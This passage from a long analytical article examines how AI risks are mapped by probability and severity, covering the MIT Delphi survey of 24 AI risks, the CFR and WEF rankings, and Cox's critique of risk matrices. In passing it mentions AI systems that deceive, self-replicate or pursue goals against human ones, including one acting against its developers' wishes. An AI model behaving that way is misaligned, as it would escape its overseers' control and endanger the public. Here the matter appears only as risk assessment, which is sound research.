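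The respondents as a group rated the chance of such an attack "moderate", which here means about even within a year. This is far above the British estimate of 5–25% over two years for attacks on data or water systems. An even chance each year would amount to 75% over two years if the years were independent.

The gap could have causes other than a real difference between the two countries. "Highly disruptive" has no minimum number of deaths or power cuts, so some respondents may have had a fairly modest attack in mind. The Council's categories are also coarse. Its "low" covers events that are improbable to highly unlikely, and its "high" starts at probable. A respondent who thought the chance was 35% had to choose between "improbable" and "even chance".

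The respondents also gave high or moderate likelihood to 28 of the 30 events, perhaps because the Council had already removed the implausible ones.

The two maps' verbal labels are not comparable either. A 20% chance is "high" in the British guide but would most naturally be "low" in the Council's survey. Combining the maps by matching their labels would put many risks in the wrong order.

The result doesn't measure how much AI adds to the danger. A cyberattack on the United States was already in the top tier of the previous year's survey, and the 2026 list had no separate entry for an attack without AI, so some respondents may have been rating cyberattacks in general.

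Impact is also defined narrowly. A high-impact event directly threatens the United States, a treaty ally or a vital strategic interest, and is therefore likely to trigger a US military response. Respondents rated an escalation of the war in Sudan the most likely of all 30 events, but it ranked in the second tier because its impact on US interests was low. An AI disaster that mainly hurt people in a country of little strategic importance to the United States would probably receive a similar rating.

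The Council left out broad trends, including technological developments, global warming and demographic change. Stares writes that such trends "could easily trigger violent conflict" but are too difficult to judge over so short a period. The survey therefore does not assess how likely or dangerous an AI arms race is, for example. Respondents could suggest additional concerns, but none of the six that the Council published involved AI.

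### Two horizons and two ranks for AI

The World Economic Forum ranks risks by severity, so a risk's rank doesn't give its probability, and a high rank doesn't mean a high expected loss. Respondents may still have taken probability into account. Someone rating the severity of AI harms "over the next two years" may choose a low score because the harms would be mild or because they seem unlikely to arrive so soon.

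The Forum also asked respondents to pick the top risk for 2026, and AI came 8th, compared with 30th in the two-year severity ranking. Only 4% of respondents chose AI, but that was enough for 8th place because even the leading risk, geoeconomic confrontation, was chosen by only 18%. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's position in this kind of vote, but they have less influence on a severity ranking, which also counts everyone else's scores.

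The World Economic Forum says AI may rank low over two years because respondents see its harms as relatively distant, or because they count them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. AI can worsen both misinformation and disinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years, and cyber insecurity, which ranked 6th. If respondents counted AI harms under these headings, those harms were already near the top of the list.

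But overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two horizons. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are also on the ten-year list, in 4th and 8th place, and AI still ranks 5th. Respondents must have expected AI itself to become more harmful, or more harmful in ways that the other headings don't cover. The World Economic Forum mentions anxiety about labour markets, societies and security.

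A risk can also rise in rank because other risks fall. Geoeconomic confrontation dropped from 1st on the two-year horizon to 19th on the ten-year horizon, which moved everything between those places up by one. But AI's own severity score also rose, by one of the largest amounts on the list. Changes in rank don't always match changes in score. AI climbed 25 places, more than any other risk, but biodiversity loss, which climbed 24, had the largest increase in score.

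### How long should the horizon be?

The main argument for a short horizon is that experts have better evidence. Experts estimating the chance of an AI-enabled attack on a water company by 2028 can examine current models, known attackers and the company's present defences. For 2036, they would also have to guess what models will be able to do, who will have access to them and how defences will have changed. The guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists a lack of evidence among the problems that can prevent officials from assessing a risk at all.

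The Forum's respondents expected the vast majority of global risks to become more severe over ten years, so a high ten-year score for AI may partly reflect general pessimism about the future.

A short horizon also makes a map more useful to people who have to act soon. A hospital manager can buy a backup generator this year, or practise working without computers. Much of this preparation is the same whatever the cause, and the British government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. AI doesn't need its own point on the map for harms like these, because a hospital that can treat patients for three days without its IT systems is safer whether an AI-assisted attacker or a faulty update has disabled them.

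This defence is weaker when AI calls for a different response. A generator doesn't help officials contain an AI system that is acting against its developers' wishes. They might need the technical ability to test the system, the legal power to have it shut down and an agreement with the country where it is running, all of which take time to arrange.

The main objection to a short horizon is that it can leave out harms that would happen later but require early action. Suppose an AI harm has a 0.5% chance of happening within two years and a 20% chance within ten, and effective safeguards take six years to build. A two-year map would put it in the second-lowest British band, alongside risks that may never need much attention. If the government waited until the two-year probability passed 5%, the harm could easily happen before the safeguards were ready.

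The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded to the removal of chronic risks from the register by calling for a thorough assessment of them over a horizon of 15 to 25 years, including extreme risks. The later *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers long-term developments but has no scale that would let officials compare them with the entries on the matrix.

Officials also have difficulty knowing in advance which AI harms are long-term. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs in November 2026 that AI systems which build better models without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". If he is right, a harm that officials classed as "chronic" in 2025 could fall within the two-year horizon of the next register.

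A map could give each AI event a two-year probability, a ten-year probability and the time needed to prepare. An entry for loss of control might then read 1% by 2028, 15% by 2036 and five years to build safeguards (all invented figures). The ten-year estimate would be much less reliable than the two-year one, so it should have a wider error bar. But a government that saw only the 1% would have little reason to start work, and could not tell from the map that waiting until 2031 might be too late.

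## What did 272 experts say when they scored AI risks by probability and severity?

None of the three maps in the previous section divides AI into separate harms and gives each one a probability. Alexander Saeri and his colleagues at the FutureTech research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at the University of Queensland set out to do this in a study published in June 2026. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI over five years. The best-known result, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that the experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes new measures against them. The meaning of this result depends a great deal on how the researchers asked the question and how they defined a catastrophe.

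### Three rounds of ratings

The researchers ran a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The first round was in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons for them, and could change their answers. They did the same in November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can learn from each other's arguments without a famous participant dominating. One expert, for example, raised their rating of the education sector's vulnerability to interacting AI systems by two steps after reading the others' reasons.

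The list of AI risks came from Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), who sorted the risks in existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert scored only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm.

This rule meant that experts didn't have to guess about unfamiliar subjects, but it also meant that different groups scored different risks. If experts who study dangerous AI capabilities worry more about AI in general than those who study toxic content, dangerous capabilities will score higher for that reason alone.

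The horizon ran to September 2030. The researchers thought that three years would tie experts too closely to current AI systems, and that ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful.

### Spreading 100 points over five levels

For each risk, MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. An expert who put 60 points on "substantial", 35 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic" was giving a 5% chance of catastrophe. This is more informative than a single score out of five because experts can show that they expect moderate harm but also see some chance of disaster.

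The published probabilities are averages of these points. A catastrophic probability of 20% therefore means that the experts gave catastrophe a 20% chance on average, not that a fifth of them predicted one. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online tool for sorting the results, describes the figure as the percentage who "chose Catastrophic".

The experts scored each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

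The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below. The other seven are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, civil rights violations and loss of privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
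| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

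If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest severity level that applied. An outcome therefore counted as catastrophic if even one kind of harm reached that level.

The financial column has a gap between the top of "severe" at $10 billion and the start of "catastrophic" at $100 billion. In an early version, "catastrophic" began at $10 billion. The researchers raised that threshold after a trial with six experts, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they didn't raise the top of "severe" to match. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made a long survey harder to complete. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion therefore had no correct place to put it, and one participant asked in a written comment what to do. Any expert who rounded such a loss up increased the probability recorded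 for "catastrophic".

It is also easier to reach the top level through financial losses than through deaths. "Substantial" starts at one death or $1 million, and "severe" at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate one death with $1 million. The top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with only $100,000.

Losses can also add up to the threshold over time. A total of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year for the whole world. At least one expert read the threshold this way in the written comments and argued that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. According to another comment, if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in an otherwise flourishing society.

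These losses would be serious, but they are probably not what most people imagine when they hear that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Experts gave only one set of points per risk, so the results don't show how much of that 10% reflects deaths and how much reflects financial losses.

The experts could count harm that accumulates around the world over five years, which weakens one of the researchers' comparisons. In *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release from the MIT Sloan business school, co-author Neil Thompson says that risks at this level would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. But a nuclear regulator's figure normally refers to a defined accident at one plant. Road traffic kills more than a million people worldwide every year, so it would be a near-certain catastrophe if its harm were added up the same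 way, yet societies tolerate it.

### The five risks with the highest severity

To rank the risks, the researchers turned each set of points into an average between 1 and 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example with 20% negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

The table shows the five risks with the highest averages under business as usual.

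| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

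"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that gain abilities such as deception, weapons development or self-replication. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" means errors that AI systems spread by accident, since deliberate disinformation has its own category.

The ranking by average severity means very little, because first and fifth place differ by only 0.05, the same as if every expert moved five of their 100 points up one level. The probabilities of catastrophe vary more, from 12.8% to 21.5%, but their intervals are wide. The researchers calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling their own raters and recalculating the average. The intervals therefore show how much each average depends on who happened to take part, but not whether the experts as a group are too worried or too relaxed.

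The clearest difference in the table is between dangerous capabilities and false information. The difference could be real even though their intervals overlap slightly. A rough calculation that treats the two groups of raters as separate samples puts the gap at 8.7 percentage points, with an interval from about 2 to 15. The gap between weapons and false information is less certain, with an interval that starts just above zero. Five risks form ten pairs, so one such result could easily be due to chance. The data don't support ranking the four risks other than false information against one another. For example, the difference between 21.5% and 21.0% is too small to show that dangerous capabilities are more likely to cause a catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks.

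The five risks with the highest probability of catastrophe are a different set. The experts gave about 17% to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the closest entry to "loss of control" in the previous section. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 17% for environmental harm and 14% for governance failure. All three risks have a higher probability of catastrophe than false information, which ranks higher on mean severity because its raters put more points on the middle and upper levels short of catastrophe.

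An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 10% and one says 90%, the average is 18%, which none of them gave. The researchers report that experts disagreed most about how many points to put on "catastrophic", and that disagreement was especially large for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

### Two axes from one set of answers

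The researchers also drew a map with mean severity on the horizontal axis and the combined probability of substantial, severe and catastrophic harm on the vertical axis. In the example above, that probability is 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%.

On most risk maps, impact describes how bad an event would be if it happened. Here both axes are calculated from the same 100 points, so an expert who moves points from "minor" to "severe" moves the risk both up and to the right. This makes it harder to tell a likely but limited harm from an unlikely disaster. Suppose one risk has all its points on "substantial", while another has half on "negligible" and half on "catastrophic". Both have a mean severity of 3, but the first is at the top of the map, with a 100% chance of at least substantial harm, and the second is halfway down, at 50%. A reader would probably judge the first risk more urgent, although it has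 no chance of causing a catastrophe.

The full distributions avoid this problem, and the researchers publish them as a heatmap with one row for each risk and one column for each level. The heatmap is the best place to start when using the study to set priorities.

### What mitigation would change

The experts expected practical measures to help with every risk, lowering mean severity by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. But even with those measures, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

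The next table compares seven risks. The figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information with mitigations come from PPC Land. The last column shows the fall as a percentage of the starting value, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
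| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 40% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% | 8 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 30% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 60% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

The researchers warn against reading the largest falls as a sign of where money would do the most good. A risk may fall a long way because experts think practical measures would work well against it, or because some measures are already under way. It may also fall further because it started higher, since a risk at 6% cannot drop by ten percentage points the way one at 21.5% can.

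The last column suggests that the size of a drop depends a lot on the starting point. Dangerous capabilities fell by 10 points and false information by 6, but both lost roughly 45% of their starting value. Competitive dynamics and environmental harm began at almost the same level, so the starting point can't explain why competitive dynamics fell twice as far. The experts may have thought that a race between AI companies would be easier to slow than the growth in data centres' energy use, but only 34 people rated environmental harm, and they were not the same group that rated competitive dynamics.

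The raters may have had different measures in mind. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because naming a figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the answers. In the comments, one expert assumed compulsory testing before release and controls on computing power, while another assumed labels showing where content came from and procedures for taking it down. A third noticed that the typical change was about five percentage points and wondered whether people were just subtracting a round number.

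The researchers did not ask what specific measures would cost or how well they would work, so their ranking does not show which risks are tractable. They say it reflects perceived danger rather than the costs and benefits of acting.

### Severity and concern give different rankings

The researchers also asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. This time the experts chose from the whole list, including risks outside their own field. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* presents the answers as a separate ranking.

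Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the top risk got only about twice as many votes as expected by chance.

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest this may be because some risks come to mind more easily for people outside the field, or because experts care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

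The second reason plausibly applies to overreliance. One expert described a slow loss of critical judgement that would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. None of the scale's ten columns measures this directly. Experts could count a death that followed a conversation with a chatbot, but they had no obvious way to score millions of people becoming slightly worse at thinking for themselves. The severity ranking therefore favours risks whose damage shows up as deaths or financial losses. The concern ranking can better reflect other harms, but it doesn't show why people chose a risk or how likely they thought it was.

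### Who would be harmed and who should act

The experts also rated the vulnerability of seven groups and 14 economic sectors. The researchers defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure (how much a group depends on or deals with AI systems) and sensitivity (how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred).

The experts gave AI users and members of the public affected by AI median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly received a 2. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors across most risks. They assigned the main responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

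These ratings would help a mapmaker decide whose losses to count and whom to ask for action, which the severity scores can't do. Experts agreed more on the extreme ratings than on the middle ones. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and the number matching it exactly met a further condition. For the groups rated, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this standard, but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones did.

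### Were the experts unusually worried?

The researchers recruited people through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They approached 826 people directly or on a participant's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. People who are alarmed about AI may be more willing to complete a three-round survey about its dangers, and people who have built a career on one risk may be especially worried about it. The panel was also 79% European or North American.

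Many of the experts also co-authored the study. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, puts the number of co-authors at 188. This overlap is less of a concern because the answers were anonymous and a small core team ran the research. According to MIT Sloan, no author with competing interests took part in the design or analysis.

The researchers acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasts, who tend to give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes. They chose specialists because most forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to have specialists decide which risks belong on the map and explain how each could cause harm, but a weaker reason to trust their figure of 21.5%, since someone who knows how an AI system could help build a weapon isn't necessarily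 good at estimating how often people will do it.

### Overlapping risks

The risk category "dangerous capabilities" includes an AI system's ability to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do these things. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus, the attack would fit both categories, so the two highest probabilities of catastrophe may partly describe the same event. MIT Sloan warns readers not to combine the probabilities into one figure because the risks overlap and may interact.

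The researchers say they chose the list partly because its categories were meant to be distinct, but concede that some overlap. A single category can also be very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing an ordinary chatbot, which call for different defences. Splitting the categories further would have made the survey too long, as experts already had to rate severity under two scenarios as well as vulnerability and responsibility. But a government that wanted to act on the results would have to split them itself.

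Competitive dynamics pose a different problem because they are a condition rather than an event. Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, told Burnham that they are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race between AI companies doesn't kill anyone by itself, but it might lead a company to skip safety tests and release a model that then helps someone attack a hospital. An expert could count the resulting deaths under competitive dynamics, cyberattacks or both. The ECB's 2020 map mixed conditions and events in a similar way.

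Experts noticed the same problem with other risks on the list. One wrote that a lack of transparency does no meaningful harm to society in itself, because all of its consequences are covered by other risks. Another called interactions between AI systems more of a catalyst than a separate risk. Rating these conditions is still useful because it shows which underlying problems experts blame for the harm, and a measure that slowed the race might reduce several risks at once. But the 16.6% for competitive dynamics and the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks should not be compared as if they referred to separate kinds of disaster.

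### How much of the risk comes from AI?

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the results, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may have become associated with the risks as people started using it everywhere, without increasing them.

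Cybercrime, for example, caused enormous losses before criminals had capable AI tools, and many of them now use AI for at least part of their work. One expert might count the whole cost of any attack in which AI played a role, while another might count only the extra damage AI made possible. The first would give a much higher probability of losses above $100 billion. An expert who rated unequal performance across groups raised the same question of how to attribute harm in medicine, where a biased formula for estimating kidney function can delay transplants for some patients. How many deaths the formula caused depends on which test doctors would otherwise have used and whether those patients could have afforded it.

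The study's two scenarios don't settle this, because both include AI. A third scenario, in which criminals and doctors had only the tools of 2020, would have let the researchers subtract the harm that would happen anyway.

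## Does a risk's position on the map put it in the right order of priority?

Even when experts judge every risk correctly, a risk matrix can put the risks in the wrong order. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explained why in 2008, and most later criticism of matrices builds on that work. Cox compares a matrix's ranking with a ranking by expected loss, which is presumably close to what people want when they multiply a probability score by an impact score.

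### How a smaller risk can rank first

Suppose a matrix uses the British probability bands, where 5–25% scores 4 and anything higher scores 5. Suppose also that each impact band is ten times the one before, and that losses of €1 billion to €10 billion score 4.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 26% | 24% |
| Loss | €1.1 billion | €9 billion |
| Matrix score | 5 × 4 = 20 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
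| Expected loss | €0.286 billion | €2.16 billion |

A outranks B, although B's expected loss is about 7.5 times as high. A's probability is only two percentage points higher, but that is enough to put it in a higher probability band. B's loss would be eight times as large as A's, but both fall in the same impact band. A still ranks higher, by 9 to 8, if the scores are added.

Bands with no upper limit can hide even larger differences. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating under an American military standard, but an ounce counts as negligible damage, so the one-ounce leak is rated "medium" and the ten-pound leak "high". Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as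 much as the other. An AI system that gives slightly harmful advice thousands of times a day could be underrated in the same way.

The top impact band can cause the same problem. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, describes a matrix whose highest impact category starts at $20 million. The matrix would treat a $20 million loss as equal in severity to a $50 billion one, which is roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil well blowout.

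### Cox's three conditions

Cox also worked out three conditions a matrix must meet for its colours to agree with expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them. In the matrix it describes, both axes run from 0 to 1, and red marks the highest priority, with green the lowest.

- **Weak consistency:** every point in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every point in a green cell.
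- **Betweenness:** a small rise in probability and impact cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks with the same expected loss have the same colour, as far as possible.

The last condition needs its qualification because lines of equal expected loss are curved, while the cell borders are vertical and horizontal. Some cells will always contain points from both sides of a line, so Cox applies the condition only to red and green and tolerates inconsistencies in the colours between them.

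These modest requirements rule out many matrices. For example, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If they did, the line of equal expected loss through the middle of that edge would slope downwards and pass through both cells. Part of the green cell would lie above the line and part of the red cell below it, so some green points would have a higher expected loss than some red ones.

Red can't appear in the left column or the bottom row either. The cells there include points with an impact or probability close to zero, where the expected loss is smaller than at many points in the green bottom left corner.

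Together, the conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and they allow no red in the second column or the second row from the bottom. A three-by-three matrix with three colours can therefore be coloured in only one way, with five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix must have seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

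Many matrices in use don't look like this. *Risk matrices* (Pickering, 2010) gives the example of a meteorite hitting someone at work. The chance is negligible, but because the result would be fatal, many matrices rate the risk above "low" and so call for some preventive action.

Cox's rule would fix the meteorite problem, but it would work poorly on a national risk map. The bottom row of the British matrix covers every probability below 0.2%. If the whole row were green, a 0.19% chance of a national catastrophe would get the lowest priority because it shares a cell with chances of one in a billion. It would be better to give the bottom row a lower limit, such as 0.02%, and leave anything less likely off the matrix. The argument against red cells in that row would then no longer apply, because it depends on probabilities close to zero.

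### How many pairs of risks can a matrix put in order?

According to Cox's best-known figure, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Pickering makes a similar calculation for a five-by-five matrix that meets the three conditions and has 3 red cells and 17 green ones. Only a comparison between red and green is certain to be right. If hazards fall evenly across the 25 cells, the chance that the first is red and the second green is 3/25 × 17/25, or about 8%.

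This calculation leaves out the pairs in which the first hazard is green and the second red. Including them doubles the share to about 16%, which still leaves more than four in five pairs without a guaranteed order. The matrix may well rank many of those pairs correctly, but its users can't tell which ones.

### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more probable risks are also the less damaging ones. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show this. Both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk's priority is low if its probability and impact are both below 0.5, medium if only one is, and high if both are at least 0.5.

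Now suppose that for every risk on the matrix, probability = 0.75 − impact. The table shows six of them.

| Impact | Probability | Product | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

All three low-priority risks have larger products than all three medium ones. The same is true of every other risk on the line. The product is impact × (0.75 − impact), which peaks at 0.141 when impact and probability are both 0.375, and falls away on either side. A risk has low priority when its impact lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and at both ends of that stretch the product is 0.125. Low-priority risks therefore have products of 0.125 to 0.141, and every medium-priority risk has a smaller one. (No risk gets high priority, because two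 numbers that add up to 0.75 can't both exceed 0.5.)

If the risks lie evenly along the line, a third of them get low priority and two thirds get medium. Four ninths of random pairs then contain one of each, and the matrix ranks all of these the wrong way round. In the other five ninths, both risks have the same priority and the user has to guess. The user therefore ranks 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin every time.

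Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in real data. They used a matrix to classify 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, based on Canadian estimates of how common each one was and their own ratings of severity. The more common infections tended to be less severe, with a correlation of −0.81. Even so, every infection rated "medium" had a higher calculated risk than every one rated "low".

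A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, landed in "medium", while a real virus with a calculated risk of at least 3 stayed in "low". The study suggests that Cox's problem is real but less common than a strong negative correlation alone would imply. The matrix's logarithmic bands probably helped, but its resolution was still poor, because the risks within "low" differed by a factor of 1,000.

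### Do AI risks show this pattern?

Vatanpour and colleagues expect probability and severity to be negatively related in many, if not most, uses of a matrix. One reason is that organisations work hardest to prevent accidents that are both likely and severe. Another is that mapmakers rarely list risks that are neither. Together, these habits leave a band of risks running from the top left of the map to the bottom right.

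Some AI risks fit this band. In the invented example in the first section, a fraud wave was much more likely than an attack on the power grid but did a fifth of the damage. Mapmakers can also create the pattern by splitting a risk by size, since an outage of a week is always less likely than an outage of at least a day.

But safeguards against AI harms are still immature, so organisations may not yet have made the worst ones rare. The experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations rated an AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure as high-impact, with about an even chance of happening within a year. Across the 30 events that Stares lists, the correlation between likelihood and impact is almost exactly zero if low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, so the experts didn't generally rate the more harmful events as less likely. However, only one of those events involves AI,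 and the Council had already removed less plausible events from the list. The MIT study of 24 AI risks can't settle the question either, because the researchers calculated both axes of their map from the same answers.

A mapmaker can check for the problem by plotting the original estimates before sorting them into cells. If they fall along a line from top left to bottom right, the colours are a very unreliable guide to priority.

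### Scores that depend on arbitrary choices

Krisper mainly objects to multiplying ordinal scores at all. Replacing the words "unlikely" and "severe" with numbers makes the multiplication look reasonable, but the product still has no meaning.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel showed how much the result can depend on such choices. According to JPT, they searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 30 different examples that presented risk matrices as good practice. A higher score meant a worse risk in 25 of these, and a lower score did in the other five. The direction of the scale can change the ranking, even though it seems like a harmless difference in style.

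When risks are ranked by multiplying their probability and impact scores, the order can depend on whether 5 or 1 is the worst score. Suppose one risk is very likely but minor, and another is in the middle on both axes. If 5 is worst, the first risk gets 5 × 1 = 5 and the second gets 3 × 3 = 9, so the second ranks higher. If 1 is worst, the products are still 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 3 = 9, but the lower number is now worse, so the first risk ranks higher. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold found such a reversal in a drilling example, where the direction of the scale decided whether "severe losses" ranked above a blowout.

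Adding the scores avoids this problem, since both risks total 6 in either direction. But adding can rank risks differently from multiplying. A risk with scores of 5 and 1 ranks above one with scores of 2 and 3 if the mapmaker adds them (6 to 5), but below it if the mapmaker multiplies them (5 to 6).

Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands and found that small changes could reorder the risks. In their example, though, the order stayed the same under the usual scoring, where higher impact scores mean worse outcomes. Boundaries can still matter under that scoring. For example, Risk A and Risk B above would tie if the top probability band started at 27% instead of 25%.

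### How people read matrices

Members of the public find it hard to compare risks on a matrix even when the scores are sound. The first section described Sutherland and colleagues' second experiment, on axis labels. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,426 people in the UK to see flood risks on a standard matrix, on a matrix with square cells, on a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or in a short paragraph of text. Participants then answered questions such as which of two risks had fallen more after the local government took action.

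People with the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers on 18 comparison questions, and people with the text averaged 7.2, which was not a significant difference. Only people with the growing-cell matrix scored significantly higher than those with the text, by about half a point. Almost everyone could do the simpler tasks, such as reading off a risk's likelihood, so the difficulty was in judging how far apart two positions were.

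Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that the British government used a matrix with growing cells in its 2020 risk register. The evidence for this design is weak, because neither experiment found a significant difference between it and the standard matrix. Changing the labels from 1–5 to 1–625 made a much larger difference.

Sutherland and colleagues also asked participants whether a city should pay to move a flood risk down one cell in likelihood or one cell in impact, at the same cost. They chose impact in about 55% of cases. Expected loss alone would give no reason to prefer either option, but the choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since a city may have good reason to fear the larger flood more.

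Colour may distort spending decisions more directly, through the bias mentioned in the first section, which leads people to favour reductions that cross a colour boundary. If each row of the British matrix had its own colour, cutting a probability from 26% to 24% would change the colour, but cutting it from 24% to 6% would not, although the second cut is far more valuable. *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) describes its evidence for this bias as preliminary, and the bias didn't appear consistently at different levels of impact.

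The format can also change the estimates that go into a map. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, asked healthcare professionals to rate the same scenarios on an ordinary matrix and on a graph where they could mark a range of values. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probability. Two AI risk maps could therefore differ simply because their makers used different formats, though the study doesn't show which format was more accurate.

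All these studies tested how people read or fill in a matrix. They did not test whether using one improves an organisation's decisions, and Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that it does.

### What a well-designed matrix can do

Much of the criticism applies to badly designed matrices, and logarithmic bands remove a large part of the problem. Suppose each band on both axes covers values ten times higher than the last, and a risk's score is the sum of its row and column numbers. Each cell then covers a hundredfold range of expected loss, and each extra point moves that range up tenfold. A risk that scores at least two points more than another therefore can't have a lower expected loss.

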